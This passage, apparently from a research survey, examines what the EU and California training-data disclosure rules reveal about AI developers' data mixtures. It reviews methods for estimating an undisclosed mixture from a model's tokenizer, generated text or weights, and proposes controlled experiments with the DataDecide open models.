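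The grades measure how well a developer completed the template, not how much an outsider can learn about the mixture. Blankvoort and colleagues scored each summary on up to 242 points, leaving out those that did not apply. Bria 3.2's summary earned a B+ and an A partly because its developer reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. Bielik, a Polish model, earned a B+ for transparency, but it is a modified version of a Mistral model, so its summary cannot cover all the text that shaped its representations.

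### What a researcher can learn from a summary

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical disclosure from a leading developer. OpenAI reports that it used more than 10 trillion text tokens, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It lists public web pages, material from partners, user data from products such as ChatGPT, and synthetic data as sources, but doesn't say how much of the data came from each. It describes the data as multilingual, with strong coverage of English and substantial coverage of the EU's official languages and others, but gives no figures for any language.

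OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, but doesn't say which version. The AI Accountability Lab found the same omission in most of the summaries it had assessed by August. Common Crawl regularly publishes new collections of pages, so without the version, nobody can look up which pages a developer had available. The template also has a field for the main website domains that the developer's crawler visited. OpenAI listed only types of site there, such as academic repositories and government resources. By August, the lab had found no developer that named the actual sites.

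A researcher could still use the summary to rule out some comparisons. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. Similar representations in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 would therefore not count as agreement between models with independent training data. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) also lists Mistral Small 3.1 as a model that Ministral 3 8B depends on.

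Such dependencies quickly become difficult to trace. Mistral released Small 3.1 in March 2025, before the duty took effect, so the model's summary is not due until August 2027.

Summaries also reveal confounds other than the text mixture, such as training on images or audio. But when two models are both trained on web pages, code, user data and synthetic text, their summaries offer little basis for predicting which one will represent a word in a particular way. In the clearest example, the AI Accountability Lab notes that Google's summary for Gemma 4 differs only minimally from its summary for Gemini 3 Pro. The two families' training data may be very similar, or the descriptions may be too general to show the differences.

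### California's AB 2013

The California law AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary that addresses 12 topics (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected it and how they processed it, and whether they used synthetic data.

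The law does not require developers to disclose the proportions of their data mixtures, but they must state how many data points their datasets contain, and may give ranges or estimates. If they gave a figure for each dataset, outsiders could calculate each one's share of the collected data. Outsiders would still not know the training mixture, because a developer can repeat a small dataset many times and use only part of a large one.

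In practice, developers can comply with much less detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes all the company's systems together in a few paragraphs. It says they use "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video, and names no datasets.

OpenAI also gives different dates in its Californian and European disclosures. The company says in the Californian disclosure that it began collecting data around 2018, but in the European one that its crawled data covers March 2013 to May 2026. Neither document explains the difference, but OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so that date probably refers to pages that someone else had archived.

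xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in late December 2025 to block the law. A federal judge refused in early March 2026 to suspend enforcement while the case continues, and xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard arguments on 18 November and, according to Popular AI, had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers must still comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins it.

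### The arguments for and against secrecy

xAI's main reason for secrecy is competition. Its complaint describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Good data is expensive to find, and xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could help rivals decide what to collect. It also argues that the law is too vague, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and takes trade secrets without compensation.

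Blankvoort and Dingemanse suggest a similar motive for DeepSeek, although the company has not confirmed it. If DeepSeek's main advantage is its carefully selected data, it can publish its training techniques without giving competitors everything they need to match its models.

Developers may also withhold their sources because of copyright, since naming a source may give its owner evidence for a lawsuit. The AI Accountability Lab found that the summaries it had reviewed by August mentioned none of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training. The copyright explanation is an inference from these omissions, and the companies do not give it themselves.

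California replies that the law requires only high-level facts about a product, and that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to reveal. The state says these facts help people compare AI systems and judge where their biases might come from. The federal judge also objected to the "generalizations and hypotheticals" in xAI's case, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports the state in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that large technology companies control information about systems the public increasingly relies on, and that disclosure laws can weaken that control.

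The secrecy argument is more convincing for an exact mixture than for the general descriptions that California requires, because developers spend a good deal on experiments to find effective mixture weights, and a competitor could copy published weights for free. California's defense depends on the law not requiring that much detail. Even if the state won completely, the present summaries would stay in place, but researchers would still lack the information they need to test the data hypothesis.

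Developers could help researchers without publishing all their training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index includes an indicator for whether a third party has direct access to the data. A company could let outside researchers count how often words appear together in its training data, as Merullo and colleagues did with OLMo's, and publish the counts for selected words. This would not reveal the documents or the full mixture. The researchers could then test whether the counts predict how the company's model represents those words.

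## Estimating an undisclosed mixture from a released model

When a developer does not publish its data mixture, researchers can look for evidence of it in the released model's tokenizer, generated text and parameters, all of which depend on training data. Methods that use this evidence can often show whether a model learned from a lot of code or from many languages, but they usually miss smaller differences. Most of them also infer the mixture from the same model whose representations the mixture is supposed to explain.

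### The order of a tokenizer's merge rules

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighboring tokens in its training text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, and the released tokenizer lists the merges in order. GPT-4o's tokenizer merged a semicolon with a line break at step 52, which would be very unlikely without a lot of code in the tokenizer's training text.

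Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned such clues into a calculation. They collect sample text from each candidate domain, replay the tokenizer's merges on it, and count every pair at every step. The pair merged at each step must have been at least as common in the true mixture as any other pair. In a made-up example with only prose and code, let k be the share of code:

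| Pair | Per 1,000 bytes of prose | Per 1,000 bytes of code | In the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "t" + "h" | 30 | 10 | 30 − 20k |
| "r" + "e" | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| ";" + line break | 0 | 30 | 30k |

If the first merge is "r" + "e", then 20 ≥ 30 − 20k, so code makes up at least 50% of the text. Also 20 ≥ 30k, so it makes up at most 67%. If the second merge is "t" + "h", then 30 − 20k ≥ 30k, which lowers the maximum to 60%. (This assumes that the first merge leaves the other counts unchanged and creates no common new pair.)

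With n domains, let cᵢ(p) be the count of pair p in domain i at a given step, and let m be the pair that the tokenizer merged. The condition is

k₁c₁(m) + … + kₙcₙ(m) ≥ k₁c₁(p) + … + kₙcₙ(p), for every other pair p

The researchers' samples differ from the developer's text, so some of these inequalities conflict. Hayase's team therefore allows violations and chooses the weights that minimize their total size. Since the weights appear only in sums, this is a linear program, a standard problem that computers can solve exactly.

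The method is very accurate under ideal conditions. Hayase and colleagues tested it on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures, 100 for each setting. With five languages, the reported errors correspond to about 0.02 percentage points for each language's share, and with five programming languages to about 0.06. With five English domains, such as books and Wikipedia, the error was about 1.3 points, because these domains use many of the same words. Random guesses were off by about 20 points.

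In those tests, the sample text came from the same sources as the tokenizer's training text. When the researchers used Wikipedia samples to analyze tokenizers trained on web text in ten languages, the error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 points. Outsiders always face some version of this problem because they don't have the developer's filtered text.

*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how common each token was in a tokenizer's training text. A token's ID reflects when the tokenizer created it, and frequency falls as ID rises in a similar way across many corpora. The method fits this relationship on known corpora, applies it to the target tokenizer, and adds up the estimates by domain. On the tokenizer of SmolLM, a fully open model, its average relative error for domain shares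 was about 6%, compared with 9.1% for the merge-order method.

Few other released tokenizers can be checked this way. The researchers list Qwen among the models whose training text is not available for comparison, although some of them work on Alibaba's Qwen team.

### What the merges say about commercial models

Hayase and colleagues also applied their method to tokenizers that companies had released by 2024.

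| Tokenizer | Estimated mixture of the tokenizer's training text | What is known of the model's training text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 84% web, 15% books | English web pages linked from Reddit |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code, 27% web, 7% books | Text and code, no shares |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 39% English, 4% other languages | Very little |
| Gemma | 46% English, 28% other languages, 26% code | Mostly English web text, mathematics and code |
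| Llama 1 | 23% books, 11% web | 4.5% books, 82% web |
| Llama 3, added merges only | 48% languages other than English, 30% code | 8% multilingual, 17% code |

The main weakness of this approach, as the two Llama rows show, is that a developer can train the tokenizer and the model on different text. For Llama 1, the researchers suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer mainly on books because books have a more standard vocabulary. The estimate could instead be wrong, but an error of 70 points for web text would be far larger than any in the controlled tests.

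Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer takes its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and adds 27,744 more, so most of its vocabulary reflects text that OpenAI chose. The first OLMo models were trained on Dolma but used a tokenizer trained on a different corpus, The Pile. *TokEval* (2026) reports experiments that compared 46 tokenizer configurations while keeping the models' training data the same, so there is no technical need for a tokenizer and its model to share training data.

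Researchers also can't use a tokenizer to learn how the mixture changed during training, because the developer fixes the tokenizer before training starts. The merges would be the same whether the model trained on code at the beginning, at the end or throughout.

### Sorting the text that a model generates

A language model learns to imitate its training text. If 15% of that text is code, a model that starts writing without a prompt should produce code about 15% of the time. Researchers can therefore generate thousands of texts, classify them by domain, and use the proportions to estimate the mixture.

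Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, did this for 92 base models. They gave each model only the marker that starts a text, collected 5,000 to 10,000 outputs, and had GPT-4o-mini sort them. To check the estimates, they used models trained on three open corpora and calculated how well each domain's share of the output correlated with its share of the corpus:

| Domain | Correlation |
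|---|---|
| Web | 0.916 |
| Reference works | 0.832 |
| Academic text | 0.824 |
| Code | 0.679 |
| Books | 0.374 |

The correlation for web text is weaker evidence than it seems, because although the p-values imply that the check covered about 28 models, those models were trained on only three corpora, so each domain has only three different true shares. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimates are accurate. If the share of code in every model's output were exactly half the share in its training data, the correlation for code would still be 1.

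The results also depend on how the classifier defines its categories. It checks for code first, counting programming questions and answers as code, and then labels anything that might be a web article as web text. "Reference" includes encyclopedias, court documents and examples of instructions with answers, so a model trained on many synthetic exam questions could appear to have learned from an encyclopedia. One of the sample outputs, from Qwen2-72B, is a set of school questions about cinema ticket prices.

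An earlier paper, *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), used a similar method with one random token as the prompt. From 2,048 outputs per model, it recovered roughly the right proportions for most of the seven sources in SlimPajama, an open dataset.

### Correcting for misclassified text

Classifiers make systematic mistakes, and Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, try to correct for them. They train a classifier on 5,000 documents per domain and then measure how often it confuses each domain with each other one. Suppose it labels 90% of web pages as web text, but also 30% of books. If it labels 66% of a model's output as web text, the true share w satisfies

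0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.66

which gives w = 60%. With more domains, the researchers put the confusion rates into a matrix C, where Cᵢⱼ is the average probability that the classifier gives to domain j for text from domain i. If p̄ is the classifier's average output for the generated text, they look for the mixture π that makes Cᵀπ as close as possible to p̄, with no negative shares and a total of one.

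The correction becomes unreliable when domains are too similar. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of web pages and 50% of books as web text. The equation becomes 0.1w + 0.5 = p, so a one-point error in p changes w by ten points. This happened when Luo's team treated C4 and Common Crawl, the web archive that C4 comes from, as separate domains, and accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 fell from 95% to 42%.

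Accuracy here is the overlap between the true and estimated mixtures, calculated as 100% minus half the sum of the absolute errors. The table gives true shares followed by estimates, in percent.

| Model | Web | Code | Books | Wikipedia | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 81.1 → 84.0 | 13.4 → 12.9 | 0.2 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 1 7B | 81.6 → 81.6 | 4.5 → 8.3 | 4.5 → 4.5 | 4.5 → 5.6 | 95.1 |
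| Llama 1 65B | 81.6 → 82.6 | 4.5 → 6.5 | 4.5 → 7.2 | 4.5 → 3.6 | 94.3 |
| Amber | 68.5 → 49.7 | 23.3 → 41.6 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 1.7 → 4.5 | 78.9 |
| OLMo 3 | 76.9 → 75.4 | 7.1 → 12.4 | 12.6 → 3.4 | 0.04 → 8.3 | 86.4 |

Most of this accuracy comes from the classifier. The correction added 0.9 to 3.9 points in the models tested with and without it. Accuracy was lower with more domains, at 66% for a Pythia model with 17 domains and 30% for StarCoder, a code model with 87 programming languages.

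The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the prompts. Luo's team used neutral prompts, which worked best overall. Prompts that asked for explanatory text lowered accuracy to 23% for OLMo 1B but raised it to 92% for Amber. When the mixture is undisclosed, a researcher can't tell which kind of prompt gives the better estimate.

The researchers also trained three GPT-2 models on known mixtures of seven domains. The method's accuracy was 88% for a mixture with 75% web text, 76% for a more balanced one, and 50% for one with 70% books. Guessing one-seventh for every domain would have scored 83% on the more balanced mixture, higher than the method's 76%. The method seems to work best on mixtures dominated by web text, which are also the easiest to guess.

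The method did better in a test with one distinctive domain. Luo and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training tokens for GPT-2 models with toxic text, and the method estimated 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The estimates were all two to three percentage points too high, but the estimated differences between models were within one point of the true differences.

### From generated proportions to training proportions

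A model might not generate domains in exactly the proportions it learned from. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, propose a formula to convert one set of proportions into the other. They start by claiming that domain i's share of the output, γᵢ, equals exp(−Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is the model's average loss on texts from that domain. They combine this with a data mixing law, an empirical formula for how loss depends on the mixture:

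Lᵢ ≈ cᵢ + bᵢ exp(tᵢ₁k₁ + … + tᵢₙkₙ)

The constants b, c and t come from earlier training experiments. Substituting −log γᵢ for Lᵢ and rearranging gives one linear equation per domain, which can be solved for the weights k:

tᵢ₁k₁ + … + tᵢₙkₙ = log((−log γᵢ − cᵢ) / bᵢ)

The first step is wrong. A text's loss determines the probability of generating that text, while a domain's share is the sum of the probabilities of all its texts. If a domain has a million possible texts, each with a probability of one in ten million, its share is 10%, but the formula gives one in ten million. The derivation also replaces the average of an exponential with the exponential of the average, which is generally different.

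The experiment could not reveal either problem. The constants are not available for large models, so Liang and colleagues generated 100,000 texts with MAP-NEO 7B, an open model, and classified them without doing the conversion. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that both this approach and the tokenizer method still have significant limits in accuracy and usability.

### Using the model's weights

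Training moves a model's parameters in directions that depend on the data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the data mixture used in fine-tuning, which is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller dataset. The method requires the parameters from before and after fine-tuning, along with labeled sample texts from each domain.

They first construct 15 intermediate models between the two sets of parameters, for example by taking weighted averages. For each model, they calculate how far a training step on each sample text would move the parameters toward their final values. Texts from a domain that was common in fine-tuning should move them further. The researchers then average the results for each domain, and a small neural network trained on models with known mixtures converts these averages into proportions.

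They tested the method on BERT and a small GPT-2 model, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. The "domains" were categories within a single dataset, such as news topics or the star ratings of reviews. The estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares.

The method is not ready to estimate pre-training mixtures. It would need the model's random initial parameters as a starting point, and developers rarely publish these. A path from those parameters to a model trained on trillions of tokens may also be very different from the one training actually took. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the method works on large models. Estimating the mixture used in continued pre-training would be a more realistic next step. Swallow could be a useful test because its starting point is public and its mixture is known,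 though its vocabulary is larger than the starting model's, which would complicate the comparison.

### Why tests on single documents don't give proportions

A much larger body of research tests whether a model's training data included a particular text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced one such test, based on the words in the text to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are not very low, the text was probably in the training data.

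These tests are unreliable on large models. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, cite earlier work in which many of them did little better than chance on models trained on The Pile. But even a perfect test would not reveal the mixture. If a developer used all of Wikipedia, the test would identify every Wikipedia article as training data, whether Wikipedia made up 1% or 30% of the total.

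Luo and colleagues tried to estimate mixtures by applying 11 methods to 5,000 documents from each domain and counting the documents each method flagged. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1, five of the methods scored between 34.8% and 35.3%. Guessing equal shares for all six domains scores 35.1%, so these methods were probably flagging about the same number of documents in every domain.

Tests on whole datasets may still help researchers decide which domains to consider. Jain and colleagues look in the tokenizer for tokens that are common in a candidate dataset but rare elsewhere. Such tokens suggest that the dataset was in the tokenizer's training text, though they don't show how large its share was.

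### Can these estimates rescue the hypothesis?

To test whether data explains the differences between Peng and colleagues' six models, a researcher could estimate the missing mixtures and check whether they match the three groups. Liu and colleagues have already done some of this work, because the 92 models they sampled include Falcon-7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

The errors are large compared with many of the differences researchers want to measure. The true mixtures of Llama 1 and OLMo 1B overlap by 90.7%, so simply guessing that Llama 1 had OLMo's published mixture would score 90.7%. LLMSurgeon scores higher, at 95.1%, but its estimates still understate how much the two models differ. They put the difference in code at 4.6 points, when it is actually 8.9.

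Such a method would probably detect the 14-point difference in code between Falcon-7B and Llama 3, though its error for Amber was larger than that. But the difference between Falcon-7B and Llama 3 is already public. A change in encyclopedia text from 5% to 10% would be much harder to detect, since the estimate for Wikipedia in OLMo 3 was off by eight points. Estimated shares also don't give the total number of tokens, which developers such as Cohere have not disclosed for some models.

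Noisy estimates also make false matches more likely. An unrelated property that also forms two pairs and a single has a one in fifteen chance of matching the study's groups. Among twenty independent properties of this kind, the chance of at least one match is about 75%. A researcher who tried several domain lists, prompts and classifiers would quickly produce that many.

The choice of domains is another problem. LLMSurgeon can only divide a model's output among the domains the researcher lists, so it would assign text from any other domain to the wrong category. Chen and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed definition of a domain. Most studies define domains by source, but grouping text by topic can work better for choosing mixtures. If the models differ mainly in how their developers filtered web pages, the estimation methods would probably miss the difference, since LLMSurgeon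 could not separate C4 from Common Crawl.

Training after pre-training can also distort the estimates. A chatbot mostly produces answers to questions, whatever its pre-training data contained. Luo's team acknowledges this limitation, and Liu's team avoided it by using only base models. But companies often don't release base versions of their most advanced models. Even a base model's output may reflect the last part of pre-training more than the average mixture, so a late increase in code like SmolLM3's could make the estimated share of code too high.

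### The circularity problem

An estimate of the mixture may depend on the representations it is supposed to explain, even if it looks accurate. A model generates text from its internal representations, so anything that changes them can also change a mixture estimated from that text.

Suppose two developers train models on identical text, but one model's architecture makes it worse at learning code. That model represents code differently and also generates less of it. A researcher who estimates the training mixture by classifying the model's output would conclude that it contained less code, and might then wrongly attribute the difference in representations to the data instead of the architecture.

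The 7-billion- and 65-billion-parameter Llama 1 models had the same data mixture, but LLMSurgeon estimated 4.5% books for one and 7.2% for the other. This gap could be sampling noise or an effect of model size. A researcher who didn't know the true mixture might attribute differences between the two models to the share of books in their training data.

The reasoning is even more circular when the estimate comes directly from representations, as when Merullo and colleagues predicted a term's frequency from how linearly the model encoded a fact. Their method can be useful for learning about hidden data, but a frequency inferred from linear encoding can't be independent evidence for why the encoding is linear. Estimates from a model's weights have a similar problem, since the weights produce the representations.

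Tokenizer estimates avoid this circularity because the developer fixes the tokenizer before training begins. But the tokenizer can itself affect how a model represents words, so a match between the estimated mixture and the representations could be due to the tokenizer rather than the training text. This is a serious concern for the subword study because, of the known design features, vocabulary size comes closest to matching the three groups.

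Researchers could reduce the circularity of output-based estimates by checking them on models that have different designs but were trained on the same text. If the estimates stayed the same when the architecture, size or optimizer changed, then different estimates for two models with undisclosed mixtures would be better evidence that their data differed. Comparing the two Llama 1 models is a small version of this check. Their estimated mixtures overlap by about 96%, while the true overlap is 100%.

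## How the hypothesis could be tested with open models

The six-model comparison could not separate the effect of data from that of model design, even if every developer published its exact mixture. Controlled pre-training experiments can separate the two, and large collections of models from such experiments are now available with public weights and training data.

### More factors than models

Peng and colleagues' six models amount to five cases, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are nearly identical. These five differ in at least eight known ways, four in training (amount of text, share of code, share of non-English text, and distillation) and four in design (vocabulary size, shared embeddings, normalization, and attention).

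Suppose a researcher expresses each difference as a number x and assumes that it changes a model's Precision@1 at some layer in proportion:

score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₈x₈

Each model supplies one equation, so there are five equations for nine unknowns. The four design features alone are enough to fit any five scores exactly. If developers published the missing figures, the four facts about training would almost certainly fit the same scores exactly too, and researchers could not choose between the two fits from the scores alone.

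Adding more released models has limited benefit. Liu and colleagues studied 92 models but lacked data composition figures for many of them because few developers release a full corpus. Released models also differ in data, optimizer and modeling decisions at the same time, so Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained their own in *DataDecide*.

### Twenty-five corpora and three seeds

DataDecide consists of 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, three random seeds and 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Models of the same size share an architecture, training settings and length of training, so they differ only in corpus and seed.

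| Source | Number of corpora | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7, a mix of web pages, code, papers and other text | 5 | Complete, or without code, code and mathematics, Reddit, or Flan (a set of tasks with answers) |
| Dolma 1.6++ | 1 | An earlier version with some added sources |
| C4, FineWeb-Pro, FineWeb-Edu, Falcon's web text | 4 | Web pages that different teams filtered |
| Falcon's web text plus Dolma's web pages | 5 | One unfiltered and four with quality filters |
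| DCLM-Baseline, another web collection | 7 | The original and six stricter selections |
| DCLM-Baseline mixed with Dolma 1.7 | 3 | 25%, 50% or 75% DCLM-Baseline |

Magnusson's team trained all three seeds of the largest size to the end, on 100 billion tokens each. For smaller sizes, they limited the second and third seeds to a quarter of the computation that a one-billion-parameter run takes. By their formula (computation = 6 × parameters × tokens), this limit cuts short only the 750-million-parameter runs.

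For each benchmark, they also calculated how much scores varied between seeds and how much average scores varied between corpora. Some benchmarks distinguish corpora well because the seed barely affects scores, and others because the corpora produce widely different scores. Researchers could make the same comparison for internal representations.

A recent study of social bias illustrates why the extra seeds matter. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured how often models prefer a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. They used the 25 largest DataDecide models, with one seed per corpus. On one benchmark, StereoSet, the score rose and fell as the share of DCLM-Baseline increased:

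| Share of DCLM-Baseline | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60.97 | 61.82 | 61.40 | 63.49 | 61.92 |

The standard deviation of these five scores is 0.95. In ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their seed, Yahia and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.84 on the same benchmark. The comparison is rough because the Pythia models have a different design, but chance could account for most of the variation among the five scores. Scores for narrower categories are even less stable. On another benchmark, the ten Pythia models' scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19 points. Running the test on the other two seeds of each DataDecide model would show which differences are real.

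### A proposed test of the subword hypothesis

The proposed experiment would apply the method from the six-model comparison (adding the vectors for two pieces of a word and looking for the whole word) to DataDecide's 75 largest models.

These models share a tokenizer, so the researcher can use the same list of words, split the same way, for every model. Putting the same few neutral words before every item would keep the start-of-text problem from distorting the results. The researcher then calculates Precision@1 at the embedding and at each of the 16 layers, giving a curve of 17 points per model. The alignment should also work better than it did in the original study, because the vectors in DataDecide's largest models have only 2,048 numbers, and 2,745 training words are enough to determine the whole rotation.

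At each layer, let S be the variance between seeds, averaged over the 25 corpora, and let V be the variance of the 25 corpus averages. Each average comes from three seeds and so still contains a third of the seed variance. The variance due to the corpus is therefore

C = V − S/3

and its share of the total is

R = C / (C + S)

If C comes out negative, the researcher counts it as zero. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

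| Layer | V | S | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 4 | 103 | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 8 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 16 | 10 | 36 | 0 | 0% |

At layer 4, nearly all the variation comes from the corpus. At layer 16, the corpus averages differ, but by less than expected from seed variation alone.

Even if the corpus has no effect, chance will produce some ratios above zero. With 25 corpora and three seeds, it should produce a ratio above about 20% at a given layer only about one time in twenty. To account for testing 17 layers, the researcher can shuffle the 75 curves into random groups of three, recalculate every ratio, and record the highest. Repeating this thousands of times shows how high a real ratio must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

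The researcher should also report the seed variance for each corpus, because some corpora may give more consistent results than others, and an average over corpora could hide this. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a grid of 72 runs in which adding synthetic text to web text lowered the standard deviation of benchmark scores between seeds by a factor of up to 2.5. That grid varied the starting parameters and the order of the data separately, with three seeds for each. DataDecide's seeds change both together, so the researcher can't tell from them which one matters more.

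A high ratio alone would not explain the three groups. If corpora differed by a standard deviation of 2 points and seeds by 0.5, the ratio would be 94%, but every curve could still have the same shape. Differences between corpora could explain what Peng and colleagues found only if some corpora produced an early collapse like Llama's while others kept a high match to the last layer, as in Gemma 2.

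The three blends of DCLM-Baseline and Dolma, with nine large models in all, allow a separate test of whether proportions matter. Each blend contains both sources, and Dolma's 2.3 trillion tokens are far more than a run of 100 billion can use up. Mao and Du recommend treating such runs as points in a classical mixture experiment and fitting a smooth function, or response surface, through the results. A standard function for two ingredients, where k is the share of DCLM-Baseline, is

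score = Ak + B(1 − k) + Dk(1 − k)

A and B are the scores for the unmixed corpora, and D measures how far blends depart from a straight line between them. If A is 60 and B is 40, a straight line predicts 50 for an equal blend. A score of 55 would make D 20.

This approach can cover more domains, but the number of runs grows quickly. The experiment that Mao and Du analyze used 512 models to cover 17 domains, and each model had only 1 million parameters outside its embeddings. Models that small may not combine word-pieces in any regular way. Comparing DataDecide's 14 model sizes would show how large a model must be before its curve takes a recognizable shape.

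### Varying the design as well

DataDecide can't show whether data matters more than design, because its models all have the same design. In a second part of the proposed test, the researcher would therefore train new models on a fixed corpus and vary three features that differ among Peng and colleagues' models: vocabulary size (65,000 or 256,000 tokens), shared or separate embeddings, and normalization once per layer or before and after each step. Training all eight resulting designs with three seeds each, on both this corpus and a second, very different one, would take 48 runs.

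The two vocabularies can come from a single tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding creates tokens in order, so the first 65,000 tokens of the larger vocabulary can serve as the smaller one. Every test word and piece in the smaller vocabulary is then also in the larger one.

Suppose Precision@1 at some layer averages as follows, again with invented numbers:

| | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 70% | 30% |
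| Corpus B | 60% | 20% |

Changing the corpus shifts the score by 10 points, and changing the design shifts it by 40. The corpus effect supports the weak version of the hypothesis, but the strong version is false for this pair of designs. The two effects might also interact, as they did for number embeddings.

| Version of the hypothesis | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: training text matters more than the seed | Ratios clearly above the shuffled ones | Ratios no higher than the shuffled ones, with similar results when comparing the vectors directly |
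| Strong: training text causes most of the difference | Corpora change the curves more than the design does, and reproduce the shapes of the three groups | Curves follow the design, whichever corpus the model trained on |
| Mixture: proportions matter | The three blends differ by more than their seeds do | The three blends differ no more than their seeds do |

The direct comparison in the first row is necessary because Precision@1 is only one property of a model. Two corpora could produce identical curves but different arrangements of the same words.

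DataDecide took about 820,000 GPU hours in total on Nvidia H100s. If GPU time is proportional to computation, each run took about 130 hours for a model with 150 million parameters and about 6,600 for one with a billion. The 48 new runs would take roughly 6,000 GPU hours at the smaller size and over 300,000 at the larger.

At the smaller size, though, enlarging the vocabulary would also make the model much larger. A 150-million-parameter model in this series has vectors of 768 numbers, so a vocabulary of 256,000 adds 197 million embedding parameters, more than the rest of the model contains. Using separate input and output embeddings doubles that number. In a billion-parameter model, the same vocabulary increases the parameter count by less than half.

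### Tracing a difference to particular text

If corpora do produce different curves, researchers could then look for the documents responsible. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) developed a way to do this for individual parts of a model. They studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

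Let f measure how strongly a head does this, and let L(z) be the loss on a training sample z. The influence of the sample on the head is approximately

I(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇ is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each of the head's parameters, and H is a matrix that describes how the gradient of the loss changes with the parameters. Giving a sample slightly more weight in training would move the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z), and multiplying by ∇f gives the resulting change in the head. H is too large to calculate exactly, so the researchers approximated it. They also limited the analysis to the part of training when the heads form.

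The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML markup, database entries, and meaningless strings of repeated characters. To check that these samples had an effect, the researchers retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used the original seeds and data order, and either removed up to 10% of the samples or duplicated them. Removing the influential samples made the heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to randomly chosen samples had little effect.

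This is direct evidence that the choice of text affects a model's internal workings. But the models eventually reached similar scores with or without the changes, and induction heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of samples in that stretch. More markup in a mixture may therefore change when these heads appear without changing the finished model much. The same could be true of the ways models combine word-pieces. DataDecide includes more than 30,000 checkpoints, so researchers could see whether differences between corpora grow or fade during training.

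The same formula could apply to subwords if f measured how close the sum of two pieces' vectors is to the whole word's vector. The method counts only a sample's direct effect on the chosen part of the model, not effects that pass through earlier layers. This limitation would matter more for subwords, because a word's vector depends on all the layers before it.

Researchers can also edit the training text to test a specific explanation. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure for doing this. The researcher chooses test items, finds the training documents that seem relevant to them, and changes those documents. The researcher then restarts training from a checkpoint just before the edited documents appear and compares the result with the original model at the same point in training. This requires the model's parameters, the optimizer's saved state,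 and the data in its original order, so it works only with unusually open models.

For subwords, the edit could change the tokenization without changing the wording. The model would receive "limit" as "li" and "mit" in half of its occurrences, instead of as one token. If the sum of the pieces then matched the whole word better, exposure to both forms would partly explain the match. A similar edit could test whether frequency causes linear encoding, which Merullo and colleagues could not establish. The researcher would remove some of the documents that mention both a subject and its object, such as France and Paris, and check whether the model encoded the relation less linearly.

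Changing a few tokens in the training data isolates one cause but may have no measurable effect. Removing many documents is more likely to have one, but it also changes the frequency of other words and the balance of domains. Nadkarni and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing every document that linked certain terms eliminated 30% of the corpus.

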